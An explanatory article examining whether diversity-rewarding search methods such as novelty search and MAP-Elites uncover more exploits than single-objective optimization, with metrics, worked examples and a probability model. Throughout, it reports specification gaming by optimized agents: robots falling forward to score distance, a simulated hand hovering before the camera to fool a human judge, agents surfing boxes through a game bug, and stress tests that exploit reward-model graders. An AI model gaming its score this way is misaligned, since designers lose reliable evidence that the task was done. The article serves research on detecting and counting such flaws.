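# Does rewarding diversity make an optimizer find more exploits?

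## How diversity-rewarding search works and what an exploit is

An optimizer is a program that produces candidate solutions, measures each one, and uses the measurements to decide what to try next. Engineers use optimizers when a solution, such as a robot's gait, is easier to test than to work out by hand. Diversity-rewarding search is a family of optimization methods that reward solutions for behaving differently from those already found, either in addition to scoring well or instead of it. Most of the methods below come from evolutionary computation, in which the program copies its better candidates with small random changes (mutations) and repeats this over many generations.

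The score is the number the optimizer tries to raise. Evolutionary researchers call it fitness, and researchers who train agents by trial and error call it reward. Single-objective search tries only to raise the score.

Suppose a designer wants a simulated robot that walks. The search program can change the robot's body as well as its movements, and the score is the distance from the starting line to the frontmost point of the body after ten seconds. A clumsy walker scores 0.7 meters, but a stiff robot 1.8 meters tall can score 1.8 by falling forward. Falling is an exploit, meaning that it earns a high score through a flaw in how the designer set up the problem, without doing the task. This example is invented, but something similar happened in 1994, when Karl Sims scored virtual creatures on their speed over the ground and they evolved tall, rigid bodies that toppled over (Lehman, Clune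 and colleagues, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, 2018).

The flaw can also be in the simulator or in what a human judge can see. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated walker that used a simulator bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. It also describes a simulated hand that hovered between the camera and an object, so that the person judging it believed it had grasped the object. The post adds that surprising solutions range from unwelcome to welcome, with no objective way to sort them, which complicates any attempt to count exploits. Falling over is an exploit if the designer wanted walking, but a designer who needed something to reach across a ditch might welcome it.

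### Novelty search

The case for rewarding difference began with a criticism of relying on scores to guide search. Raising a score can lead search into a dead end when the score gives no credit to the intermediate steps that a real solution needs. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call this deception and illustrate it with the finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder the more a person pulls. To escape, the person must first push their fingers together, so a score that measured how far apart the fingers were would steer search away from the solution.

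One of their examples is a two-legged robot learning to walk. Its first attempts all end in a fall. A score based on distance favors the robot that falls the farthest, and getting better at falling probably does not lead to walking. This dead end is also an exploit of sorts, but a dead end need not be an exploit. A robot stuck in a blind alley near the exit of a maze is in a dead end because every small change makes its score worse, yet it earned its middling score fairly.

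Lehman and Stanley's remedy was to drop the score from the selection of parents altogether. In novelty search the designer first decides what counts as behavior, for instance the place where a robot ends up, and how to measure the distance between two behaviors. The program runs each new candidate, notes its behavior, and finds the *k* most similar behaviors among the current population and a stored record of past ones, the archive. The candidate's novelty is its mean distance from those neighbors:

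$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here *x* is the new candidate, μᵢ is its *i*-th nearest neighbor, and the designer chooses *k* by experiment. With *k* = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbors are 1, 2 and 3 units away has a novelty of 2. A robot whose nearest neighbors are 6, 7 and 8 units away has a novelty of 7, so it is more likely to become a parent. Any candidate whose novelty passes a set threshold also enters the archive, so later candidates that repeat it get little credit. The program then mutates the most novel candidates and starts again. It checks whether a candidate has solved the task only to know when to stop.

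Lehman and Stanley ran the same evolutionary program in a deceptive maze 40 times with a reward for novelty and 40 times with a reward for getting close to the exit. The program solved the maze in 39 runs when rewarded for novelty and in three when rewarded for closeness. A control that chose parents at random did about as well as the closeness reward, solving the maze in four runs.

The result depends on the robot having a limited number of ways to behave differently. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, a robot could end up somewhere new by wandering into the open, and novelty search solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for score-based search. The result also depends on how behavior is measured. In the enclosed maze, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs when each robot's behavior was recorded only as its distance from the exit.

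### MAP-Elites

Pure novelty search ignores how well a behavior performs, which designers usually care about. Quality-diversity search also takes performance into account. *Quality Diversity* (2016) describes its aim as finding as many kinds of behavior as possible and the best-performing example of each. The best-known algorithm of this type is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud still treat it as the canonical one in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026).

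Diversity-rewarding search relies on a behavior descriptor, a short list of measurements used to classify a solution's behavior. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the descriptor, which describes how a solution solves the problem, from the score, which measures how well it does so. For a six-legged robot, the descriptor might be the pattern in which its feet touch the ground. Despite the name, a behavior descriptor can also include features of the body, such as height or weight.

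1. The designer chooses the descriptors and cuts the range of each into intervals. The intervals form a grid, and each square of the grid is a cell.
2. The program generates some random solutions, tests them, and puts each into the cell that matches its descriptor. If two land in the same cell, the higher score stays.
3. The program picks a filled cell at random, copies the solution that holds it (the elite), and mutates the copy.
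4. It tests the copy and records both its score and its descriptor.
5. If the matching cell is empty, or its holder has a lower score, the copy moves in and the program throws the old holder away. Otherwise it throws away the copy.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until time or computing power runs out.

The grid of elites in MAP-Elites is also called the archive. Novelty search uses its archive to record where the search has been, while MAP-Elites breeds new solutions from its archive and returns it as the final result. Some cells may stay empty, either because no possible solution fits them or because the search never found one.

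The robot that should walk makes a small worked case. Let the descriptors be the number of legs (two or four) and height: short is under 0.7 meters, medium is from 0.7 to 1.4, and tall is anything above that. This gives six cells. The run opens with two random robots. One has two legs, stands 0.5 meters tall and staggers to a score of 0.4. The other has four legs, stands 1.0 meter tall and shuffles to 1.1. Five updates might then go like this:

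| Update | Elite copied (score) | What the mutation does | Cell of the copy | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two legs, short (0.4) | Height rises to 0.9 m; it still staggers | Two legs, medium | 0.7 | Takes the empty cell |
| 2 | Four legs, medium (1.1) | Stride changes | Four legs, medium | 0.9 | Holder stays with 1.1 |
| 3 | Two legs, medium (0.7) | Height rises to 1.8 m; it falls forward | Two legs, tall | 1.8 | Takes the empty cell |
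| 4 | Two legs, tall (1.8) | Two more legs, height 1.7 m; it falls forward | Four legs, tall | 1.7 | Takes the empty cell |
| 5 | Two legs, tall (1.8) | Height drops to 1.3 m; it falls forward | Two legs, medium | 1.3 | Replaces the walker with 0.7 |

The archive now looks like this:

| | Short | Medium | Tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two legs** | 0.4, walks | 1.3, falls | 1.8, falls |
| **Four legs** | empty | 1.1, walks | 1.7, falls |

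Three of the five elites are exploits, and all three use the same flaw, or exploit mechanism, which is that the score counts body length as distance covered. A single-objective search that kept only its best solution would have ended with just the robot that scored 1.8. MAP-Elites also kept two more fallers and two walkers. The walkers could still be replaced, because a walker keeps its cell only if it covers more ground than a robot in that cell could gain by falling. For example, a four-legged robot 1.3 meters tall that fell forward would replace the walker that shuffles to 1.1.

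Updates 4 and 5 depend on a feature that Mouret and Clune count among the method's strengths. A solution in one cell can be the parent of the best solution in another. When they traced the ancestry of four elites from an experiment with small neural networks, they found lines of descent that had crossed long stretches of the grid. Good ideas spread this way, and exploits can too, because the replacement rule only compares two scores and doesn't check what the designer intended. An exploit can have many cells to spread through. Bendib and colleagues, for example, use a grid of 50 by 50 cells and test 200,000 candidates in each run.

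### Other forms of diversity pressure

Lehman and Stanley combined the search for quality and diversity before MAP-Elites, in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (2011). They kept the novelty measure and added a second objective. For each creature, the program finds the 15 others most similar in body and counts how many have a lower score. A creature can therefore do well by being unusual, by outscoring creatures with similar bodies, or by some mixture of the two. Lehman and Stanley made the competition local because some body types can never match others. If ants had to compete with cheetahs on speed, for example, the search would soon eliminate the ants.

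They tested novelty search with local competition on virtual creatures that had to travel as far as possible, using height, mass and number of active joints to measure difference. Search for score alone generally converged on one body plan. Search for novelty alone collected many bodies, but none could travel far. Novelty with local competition typically kept worm-like, one-legged and four-legged movers in a single run, but its best scores were lower than those from combining novelty with competition among all creatures, which produced the highest scores. The main difference from MAP-Elites is that a newcomer in local competition has to beat its nearest neighbors, wherever they are, rather than the one holder of a fixed cell.

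Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it over many trials. It has no grid and usually produces one agent with one way of doing the task. A designer can add diversity pressure, meaning any rule that rewards or preserves solutions because they behave differently from others, by training several agents in turn and changing what earns reward. The bluntest version withholds the reward for behavior that an earlier agent found. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) does this with agents that learn to score in a hockey game. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022) switches between two rewards instead. An attempt earns the normal task reward if it differs enough from the existing agents' behavior, but if those agents might well have made the same attempt, it earns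 a reward for moving away from them.

None of these rules checks whether a robot walks or falls over. They use a score and a measure of difference, and a robot that falls over in a new way can do well on both. Some researchers now use this to find exploits on purpose. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) run MAP-Elites against language models that grade steps of reasoning, and keep the most damaging exploit in each cell. They argue that a single-objective attack tends to return many variants of the same exploit.

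Most people who build an archive want good solutions in it, but an algorithm that keeps the best solution of every kind may also keep the best cheat of every kind. Does rewarding diversity uncover flaws that a search for score alone would have missed, or does it mostly store exploits of the same flaw in many categories of the archive?

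## What it means to find more exploits

One search can find more exploits than another in at least five senses:

- Time to the first exploit is the number of candidates the search tests before one of them exploits a flaw.
- The number of exploiting candidates includes every exploit the search tests, even those it throws away.
- The number of exploited cells is how many cells of the grid have an exploit as their elite.
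- The number of mechanisms is how many different flaws the exploits use.
- The severity of the worst exploit is how much the most successful one gains from its flaw.

The number of exploiting candidates can grow while the number of exploit mechanisms stays the same. For example, once MAP-Elites has stored a robot that falls forward, it may copy that robot hundreds of times, and most of the copies will also fall, but falling forward still counts as one mechanism.

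A comparison also has to treat both searches alike. MAP-Elites returns many more solutions than a search that keeps only its best, so the solutions they return are a poor measure of what they found. Mouret and Clune dealt with this problem by giving each algorithm the same number of tests, recording every candidate that the other algorithms tried, and sorting those candidates into the same grid as those from MAP-Elites. The same procedure would work for exploits.

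### Coverage and severity

Shihab and Afrin give exact definitions for exploited cells and for severity. They start with a correct worked solution to a math problem and edit it so that the final answer becomes wrong. A grading model scores both versions between 0 and 1. The exploit gain of an edit *z* is the rise in score, but only if the edit turned a right answer into a wrong one:

$$\ell(z) = \begin{cases} \max(0,\; S_{\text{edited}} - S_{\text{original}}) & \text{if a correct answer becomes wrong} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

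An edit that makes a right answer wrong and raises the score from 0.60 to 0.75 has a gain of 0.15, but if the answer stays right, the gain is zero. Shihab and Afrin count an edit as an exploit if its gain is above a threshold ξ, which they set to zero for their main counts.

Let the grid have *M* cells. *V* is the set of cells in which the search has scored at least one valid candidate, and *C*<sub>ξ</sub> is the set of cells whose elite is an exploit. Visitation coverage and exploit coverage are the two fractions

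$$\rho_{\text{visit}} = \frac{|V|}{M}, \qquad \rho_{\text{exp}} = \frac{|C_\xi|}{M}.$$

Shihab and Afrin's grid has 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five sizes. Suppose a search tries edits in 20 cells and finds exploits in eight. Its visitation coverage is 0.80 and its exploit coverage is 0.32. Exploit coverage alone doesn't distinguish the 12 cells where the search tried edits and found no exploits from the five where it tried none.

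Neither fraction measures severity. Shihab and Afrin tested one grading model that had exploits in all 25 cells but a largest gain of only 0.005, and another that had exploits in 10 cells but a largest gain of 0.294.

Even the severity of a single cell is hard to pin down. The true figure is the largest gain of any possible edit that belongs in the cell, and the elite is only the best edit that the search happened to test:

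$$g(c) = \sup_{z \in c} \ell(z) \;\geq\; \ell(\text{elite of } c)$$

If a search tests 40 edits in a cell and the best gains 0.10, the worst exploit there gains at least 0.10. A forty-first edit, worded differently, might gain 0.30. More testing can raise the estimate but can't lower it, and testing may never cover every design, since Mouret and Clune point out that infinitely many may fit one cell. They propose a measure called precision, which compares each elite with the best solution that any run of any algorithm found for its cell. Precision can reveal a weak search, but not an exploit that every run missed.

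### Counting cells and counting flaws

Suppose a designer scores walking robots by the distance to their frontmost point, as before, and sorts them by height and weight into a grid of ten by ten cells. Each height interval covers 0.2 meters, up to a maximum of 2 meters. The best robots that actually walk score 0.8 meters, whatever their size. A robot taller than 0.8 meters scores higher by falling forward, so robots that fall fill the six tallest rows. The archive then holds 60 exploiting elites and has an exploit coverage of 0.60, but all 60 use the same flaw. If the designer halved both the height and weight intervals, the grid would have 400 cells and that flaw could fill 240 of them.

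Now suppose that falling earns nothing, but short, heavy robots in one cell can exploit three errors in the simulator. The first throws them forward for a score of 3.0, the second lets them slide for 2.5, and the third lets them vibrate through the floor for 2.0. The search finds all three exploits, but the cell keeps only one elite, its highest-scoring robot.

| | One flaw usable in 60 cells | Three flaws sharing one cell |
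|---|---|---|
| Exploiting elites | 60 | 1 |
| Exploit coverage | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Mechanisms found by the search | 1 | 3 |
| Mechanisms visible in the archive | 1 | 1 |
| Highest exploiting score | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Counting each exploiting elite as a separate flaw would overcount by 59 in one archive and undercount by two in the other. An honest solution can also hide a flaw by outscoring the exploit in every cell where the exploit works. The designer could recover the hidden flaws from a log of all the candidates. The log would also show the time to the first exploit and the number of exploiting candidates, which the archive doesn't record.

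Real tests show signs of such overcounting. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) looked for starting conditions that make a trained agent crash a simulated spacecraft. A crash is a failure rather than an exploit, but counting crashes raises the same problem. The researchers sorted runs into cells by where the craft first touched the ground and how fast it was descending. MAP-Elites and novelty search found crashes in many more cells than random testing did, but the crashes tended to end in more similar states. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in many different places and then hit the same edge of the landscape.

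Software testers have measured how large the error can get. In fuzzing, they feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it crash. Many inputs can trigger one bug, so fuzzing tools group crashes by indirect signs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) compared two of these signs with the actual bugs in the program cxxfilt. Grouping by which parts of the code had run gave 57,044 supposedly unique crashes, which came from nine bugs. Grouping by the last three functions on the program's call stack gave 595 groups. About 16% of these groups matched more than one bug, and one bug had no group of its own, so a tester who kept one crash per group could have missed it. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes both kinds of error in tests of firmware, the software built into devices.

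A cell in an archive is also an indirect sign, because it groups solutions by what they do rather than by the flaw they use. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* avoids this problem by counting everything a single patch fixes as one bug. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes an automatic software repair system that applies the same idea. The system tries each new patch on the crashes that are still unpatched and treats those it resolves as duplicates. The designer of the walking robots could apply a similar test by measuring distance from the rearmost point of the body. The distances for all 60 robots that fall would drop to about zero, which suggests that they share one mechanism.

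The patch has to be narrow for this test to work. A ban on robots over 0.8 meters would also remove all 60 fallers, along with every other exploit that needs a tall body. A patch can also open a new flaw. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah tried to evolve jumping by scoring virtual creatures on how high their center of gravity rose, and some evolved into motionless towers. He then scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures evolved a long pole with a heavy head, toppled over, and swung their foot into the air. Under the patch test, these are two mechanisms, because the change that defeated the towers did not defeat the topplers. Someone else might count them as one, because both use height to avoid jumping.

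Sorting exploits by mechanism takes time and judgment. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test of how well language models find bugs, says that tracing every finding by hand is impractical, so one defect may appear several times in its records. This difficulty is probably why researchers report candidates and cells more often than mechanisms.

### Deciding what counts as an exploit

All five quantities depend on someone deciding which solutions are exploits, and researchers don't always agree. Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to collect gaits for a six-legged robot, so that it could switch gaits if damaged. Their descriptor was the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. They expected the cell for no foot contact to stay empty, but the search filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues list this gait among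 legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, call it an exploit. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers.

Walking on its elbows doesn't violate the simulator's physics, so whether the gait counts as an exploit depends on what the designer wanted, as it did for the robot that falls over. The gait is useful for a robot with six broken feet, but not for one that carries a camera on its back.

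Lehman and colleagues judge a similar case differently. Experimenters disabled a robot arm's gripper so it couldn't open, but MAP-Elites found a way to strike a box so that the impact forced the gripper open around it. Lehman and colleagues mention no error in the physics, but they class the case with exploited bugs and say that it undermined the experimenters' intent. Unlike the elbow-walker, which did something its designers thought impossible, the gripper did something its designers had tried to prevent.

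A tactic can also be legal but unwanted. The hockey agents of Fuchs and colleagues use some of the controls that human players have, with limits on how fast they can react. A shot that beats the computer-controlled goalie nearly every time might be an exploit, or it might be a skill that the developers want to reward. The method can't distinguish between the two, so playtesters decide. Fuchs and colleagues add that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them. Some of their agents scored without shooting, and the researchers' software missed these strategies because it recorded a strategy only when an agent took a shot.

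Even with a physics bug, whether a trick counts as an exploit can depend on what the designers wanted. If a robot is meant for the real world, a trick that works only in a faulty simulator is clearly an exploit. It is less clear when only the simulated world matters. Dharna and colleagues describe a hide-and-seek game in which agents climbed onto a box and surfed on it to their opponents' shelter. They could do this because the game let agents push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground. The designers had wanted strategies like those a human might try, so surfing was an exploit, but the same rule could be a feature in a game about hovering vehicles.

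A solution suspected of being an exploit can also turn out to be correct. Lehman and colleagues report that Babak Hodjat evolved rules for forwarding a selected signal and got a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters tested it on every possible case, expecting to find a bug, but it was right every time. It used the order in which the system evaluated its rules. The test could settle whether the solution worked because the task was completely defined. Shihab and Afrin's math problems have a similar advantage, since a program can check the final answer.

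Formal definitions of exploits assume that someone has written down the true objective, which is what the designer intended. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses a definition from Skalse and colleagues that compares this objective with the reward an agent receives. Researchers can then identify exploits by calculation. But a designer who could write down the true objective completely could often have used it as the score.

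The number of exploits depends on the rule for counting them, even when people agree on what happened. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent carried out the action and its commands show the purpose. Its auditors left out 11 borderline cases, such as a brief edit to a local build script, and recorded ambiguous cases of specification gaming separately. They counted attempts that the agent later reversed, which would be excluded under a rule that an exploit must raise the score.

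Two searches can still be compared despite some disagreement about what counts as an exploit, if the same people apply the same rule to both. But a search that rewards unusual behavior will probably produce more disputed solutions, so a broad definition of an exploit could make rewarding diversity look worse than it is. Counting exploits with and without the borderline cases would show whether the result depends on them.

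### Which count matters to whom

A tester who uses diversity pressure to look for flaws mainly cares about how many mechanisms the search finds, because each one is something to fix. The 60 fallers count as one mechanism, though the repeats do show how widely the flaw applies. The time to the first exploit also matters if each test uses a lot of resources, and severity helps the tester decide what to fix first.

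For someone who wants to use the solutions in the archive, the number of exploited cells matters more than the number of distinct flaws. A person who picks a robot at random from the full 100-cell archive has a 60% chance of getting one that falls over, whether those robots exploit one flaw or ten. In the archive where three flaws share a cell, the same person has a 1% chance of picking an exploit, but the tester misses two of the flaws. An experiment that finds more exploited cells under diversity pressure therefore supports the user's worry, but it doesn't show that the tester has learned of any new flaw.

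## Why rewarding difference could find more exploits, and why it might not

The argument that diversity pressure finds more exploits has four premises:

1. Flaws often allow behavior that honest solutions can't reach, so a search for new behavior tends to run into them.
2. In MAP-Elites an exploit only has to beat the holder of its own cell, so weak exploits survive.
3. The elite of one cell can produce elites for others, so a trick found once can spread.
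4. If no honest solution can fill a cell, only an exploit can.

All four are plausible, but each has limits, and a search for score alone has advantages of its own.

### Flaws that allow unusual behavior

Physical laws limit what a robot can do. A simulator error can remove some of those limits, so a robot that uses the error may end up somewhere it could not otherwise reach. Suppose a designer records where each robot stops. Robots that walk normally stop within 1 meter of the start, but a simulator error throws one robot 8 meters. That robot is at least 7 meters from every other robot, so novelty search gives it a novelty of at least 7 and probably makes it a parent, even if the designer's score gives no credit for distance.

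In *Novelty search* (2019), Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx propose that novelty search behaves in the long run as if it were picking behaviors uniformly at random. A program can't do this directly because it can only choose designs, and random designs don't produce all behaviors equally often. Suppose the possible behaviors are divided into a grid of 100 equal cells, and only one random design in 100,000 lands in a certain cell. A search that sampled behaviors uniformly would land there about once in 100 trials, or 1,000 times as often, so it would find a flaw that works only in that cell far sooner than random testing would.

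But sampling behaviors evenly doesn't favor flaws over anything else that is new. The chance of finding an exploit depends on how much of the range of behavior it occupies, and rewarding novelty doesn't help find an exploit that looks ordinary. For example, if the designer records only how far the front of the body gets, novelty search treats a robot 0.8 meters tall that falls forward the same as one that walks 0.8 meters.

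Being thrown 8 meters also becomes less novel as the archive fills with robots that the error threw that far. Novelty search then favors other behaviors, whereas a search for score would keep breeding from a high-scoring exploit. Novelty search could therefore find more exploit mechanisms while testing fewer candidates that use them.

In practice the sampling may be less even than the theory suggests. *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* (Wiegand, 2020) tested a simplified novelty search in a space with no boundaries. It ran seven versions that kept a breeding population separate from the archive, 50 times each. Within 500 generations, the archives in all seven versions had stopped covering more of the space, though they were still adding solutions between those they already had. The paper measured distances between designs rather than behaviors, so this isn't a direct test of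 how novelty search samples behavior. But it suggests that the search might never find a flaw far from everything in the archive.

Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, used simple mathematical examples to show that the archive offsets biases in where the search goes. Some of these biases come from poor measures of behavior, and others arise because equal changes in a design can change behavior by very different amounts.

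### Weak exploits that survive

The first version of an exploit may be weak. For example, a robot might use a simulator error to slide 0.3 meters when the best walkers cover 0.8. A single-objective search would soon replace the sliding robot with walkers. MAP-Elites keeps it until another robot in the same cell scores higher, and a later mutation might lengthen the slide.

The same protection is one of the main reasons to use quality-diversity search for legitimate purposes. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret's *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?* (2019) hypothesizes that quality-diversity search protects intermediate solutions, or stepping stones, that a search for score alone would discard.

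Diversity pressure doesn't always give this protection. Mouret and Clune compare MAP-Elites with their earlier algorithm, which rewarded each solution for being different and for its score against the whole population. If a solution was the best yet of a common kind that scored only moderately well, the earlier algorithm would reward it little on either count and might lose it, while MAP-Elites would keep it. Likewise, the earlier algorithm might lose a weak exploit in a crowded part of the grid, even if it was the best of its kind and MAP-Elites would have kept it.

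The exploit gains less from this protection because honest solutions get it too. If a grid has 100 filled cells, the sliding robot is the parent of only about one candidate in 100. It also loses its cell as soon as a walker of the same kind covers 0.4 meters. Protecting a weak exploit can shorten the wait for a strong one that descends from it, but not the wait for the first exploit.

### Goal switching

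Goal switching, in which the offspring of one cell's elite becomes the elite of another cell, is common. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) describes sound-evolution experiments in which almost every new elite had its parent in another cell, compared with 63.2% in earlier studies. These experiments recorded more switches than earlier work on sound partly because the program redrew its grid during the run and sorted the sounds into it again.

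Most switches seem to cover short distances. When Mouret and Clune traced the parents of elites in their neural network experiment, most came from nearby cells, and none in their sample came from more than halfway across the grid. An exploit would therefore probably spread between neighboring cells. They also cite a 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than a separate search for that cell did, so switching can also improve scores.

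A trick can only spread if it works on other kinds of solution. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) argues that high-performing solutions have much in common even when they behave differently, so the elites of a grid are likely to occupy a small part of the space of possible designs. If so, a small change to one elite has a good chance of producing another. Falling forward is an easy trick to spread because the same stiff body works at any height and only the score changes.

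Novelty search favors parents whose offspring behave in many different ways, even though it has no cells to protect. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues tested this in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) on an artificial mathematical problem, a robot in a maze, and a robotic arm that pushes a ball. For the maze and the arm, they divided the possible outcomes into 2,500 squares and made 5,000 mutants of each design to measure how many squares the mutants reached and how evenly they were spread. Under novelty search, both measures rose and stayed high over 1,000 generations.

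Doncieux and colleagues' result suggests that novelty search would especially favor some exploits, though they did not study exploits themselves. If a simulator error threw a robot in a different direction after every small mutation, the robot's offspring would land in many different places. Novelty search would keep selecting robots from that family long after it had stopped selecting robots that an error always threw to the same place.

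Goal switching gives more reason to expect one exploit to spread to more cells than to expect a search to find more exploit mechanisms. *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) describes an experiment that disabled goal switching by preventing offspring from taking any cell but their parent's. The search then made fewer replacements and ended with more unique solutions, so switching had evidently been filling several cells with the same solution. One solution can hold many cells in this algorithm because each cell has its own set of objectives. In an ordinary behavior grid, a solution can hold only one cell, so switching would fill several cells with close relatives instead.

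Goal switching can also eliminate weak exploits. Suppose the sliding robot that scores 0.3 holds a cell for tall robots. If a mutant of a faller from the next cell scores 1.8, it replaces the slider before anyone learns what the error the slider exploits could do. The cell still contains an exploit, but the grid has one fewer mechanism.

### Cells that should stay empty

Mouret and Clune note that a grid of heights and weights may include cells that physical laws make impossible to fill. A search that selects only for score would favor such a combination of height and weight only if it seemed likely to score well. MAP-Elites accepts the first solution that lands in an empty cell, whatever its score, so if a simulator error makes the impossible combination possible, solutions that rely on the error have a permanent place in the archive.

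The premise is close to true by definition. In practice, the effect depends on how many impossible cells a grid has and whether a flaw lets the optimizer fill them. In a faithful simulator, they stay empty. Designers can also be wrong about what is impossible. Some robots, such as the six-legged one that walked on its elbows, filled supposedly impossible cells without breaking the simulator's physics.

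A robot can also use a flaw without getting a high score. If it uses a simulator error to reach an impossible cell but scores only 0.1, it gains a place in the archive but doesn't count as an exploit for this comparison. A tester could still discover the error from it, and its descendants could score well.

### Advantages of searching for score alone

Rewarding diversity spreads effort thinly. A run of 200,000 tests on a grid of 50 by 50 cells allows an average of 80 tests per cell. Doubling the number of intervals on each side would reduce the average to 20. The search might never reach an exploit that takes 1,000 small improvements to develop.

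Novelty search can spread its effort even more thinly, because no score directs it toward good solutions. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) warns that in a large space of behaviors, novelty search can spend most of its resources on regions that will never lead to anything promising. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) notes that measurements unrelated to the task can cause the same problem, and its experiments therefore reward the score as well as novelty. A region with no good honest solutions might still contain a flaw, but a search that covers thousands of such regions can spend little time on each.

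An exploit may also lie at the end of a smooth path, on which each small change raises the score, and plain optimization is good at following such paths. *Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search* (Templier, Grillotti and colleagues, 2024) compared several quality-diversity algorithms with evolution strategies, a form of single-objective search that generates candidates around a current best guess and moves the guess toward the highest scorers. On a simulated two-legged walker, MAP-Elites spread its tests evenly over the grid, while the evolution strategy concentrated most of its tests in a few cells. The evolution strategy reached a median best score of 3,967, compared with 2,114 for MAP-Elites.

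In another task, a four-legged robot had to reach a target in a maze. Evolution strategies found ways to make it jump over the wall, and scored higher than any of the quality-diversity algorithms. If the designers wanted the robot to find its way through the maze, the jump is an exploit that plain optimization found and diversity pressure did not. Templier and colleagues' hybrid method also found the jump. It normally rewards candidates for both their score and their closeness to a chosen behavior, but the version they tuned for this task gave closeness no weight.

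This is the clearest case against the four-premise argument, though it has weaknesses. Templier and colleagues aimed for at least five runs per method on this task. The robots' controllers were also large neural networks, which MAP-Elites had trouble improving on all three tasks that used them. Its failure to jump the wall may therefore come more from how it generates candidates than from how it spreads its effort. In the same paper, when wheeled robots that could not jump had to solve flat mazes, the evolution strategies got stuck behind walls, and MAP-Elites found the target sooner than the hybrid did.

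When exploits share a cell, the archive also drops the lower-scoring ones. They can no longer become parents, so the search loses any exploits that might have descended from them. Finer cells would separate more exploits, but each cell would get fewer tests.

A search that rewards diversity also spends effort on varying honest elites. In an archive with five exploits and 95 honest solutions, only about 5% of new candidates have an exploiting parent. If an exploit scores higher than every honest solution, a single-objective search soon breeds almost entirely from that exploit. It may well test more exploiting candidates in total, even if nearly all of them use the same flaw.

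### A model of the trade-off

A simple calculation shows how these considerations can pull in different directions. Suppose there are several exploits, each with its own mechanism, and each trial finds exploit *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. A trial never finds more than one. The expected number of trials until the first exploit is

$$E[\text{wait}] = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

The chance that *N* trials all miss exploit *i* is (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴺ, so the expected number of different exploits after *N* trials is

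$$E[\text{kinds}] = \sum_i \left(1 - (1 - p_i)^N\right).$$

The table applies these formulas to five exploits with invented probabilities, so the results are an illustration rather than evidence about any real search.

| Search | Chance per trial of each exploit | Expected wait for the first | Expected kinds in 2,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 0.001 for all five | 200 trials | 4.3 |
| Focused, smooth path | 0.01 for one, 0.00005 for the other four | 98 trials | 1.4 |
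| Focused, deceptive score | 0.0001 for one, 0.00005 for the other four | about 3,300 trials | 0.6 |
| Diverse, spread too thin | 0.0001 for all five | 2,000 trials | 0.9 |

When there is a smooth path to one exploit, the focused search finds its first exploit in about half the time the diverse search takes. It also tests about twice as many exploiting candidates, roughly 20 in 2,000 trials compared with 10, but almost all of them use the same exploit. After about 200 trials, the two searches have found about the same number of kinds of exploit. After that, the diverse search is ahead, so a short experiment and a long one could give opposite results about which search finds more kinds.

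The focused search loses its head start if the score is deceptive, meaning that the steps toward the exploit lower the score before they raise it. The table shows a case where this cuts the focused search's chance of finding the easy exploit from 0.01 to 0.0001. The diverse search then finds its first exploit sooner and finds more kinds in 2,000 trials. It would still do better on both measures, though by less, if a larger grid cut all five of its chances to 0.0001. But with those lower chances, it would take about 20 times as long to find its first exploit as a focused search with a smooth path, and it would find fewer kinds in 2,000 trials.

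The model assumes that the chances stay the same throughout a run, but in a real search they change with every discovery. Goal switching could make related exploits much easier to find after the first success, and a single-objective search that has settled on one exploit could become less likely to find any other. The model also takes the chances as given, so measured comparisons are needed to determine which row of the table a real search resembles.

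Some experiments have measured how much a deceptive reward hinders a search, though for intended solutions rather than exploits. In *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*, Feiden and Garcke (2023) tested several methods on 100 generated mazes, six times each. Failed attempts were scored by how close the robot ended up to the exit, so the search could get stuck in any dead end near the exit. MAP-Elites solved about 87% of the mazes, while an evolution strategy that optimized only the score returned a solution for 18%.

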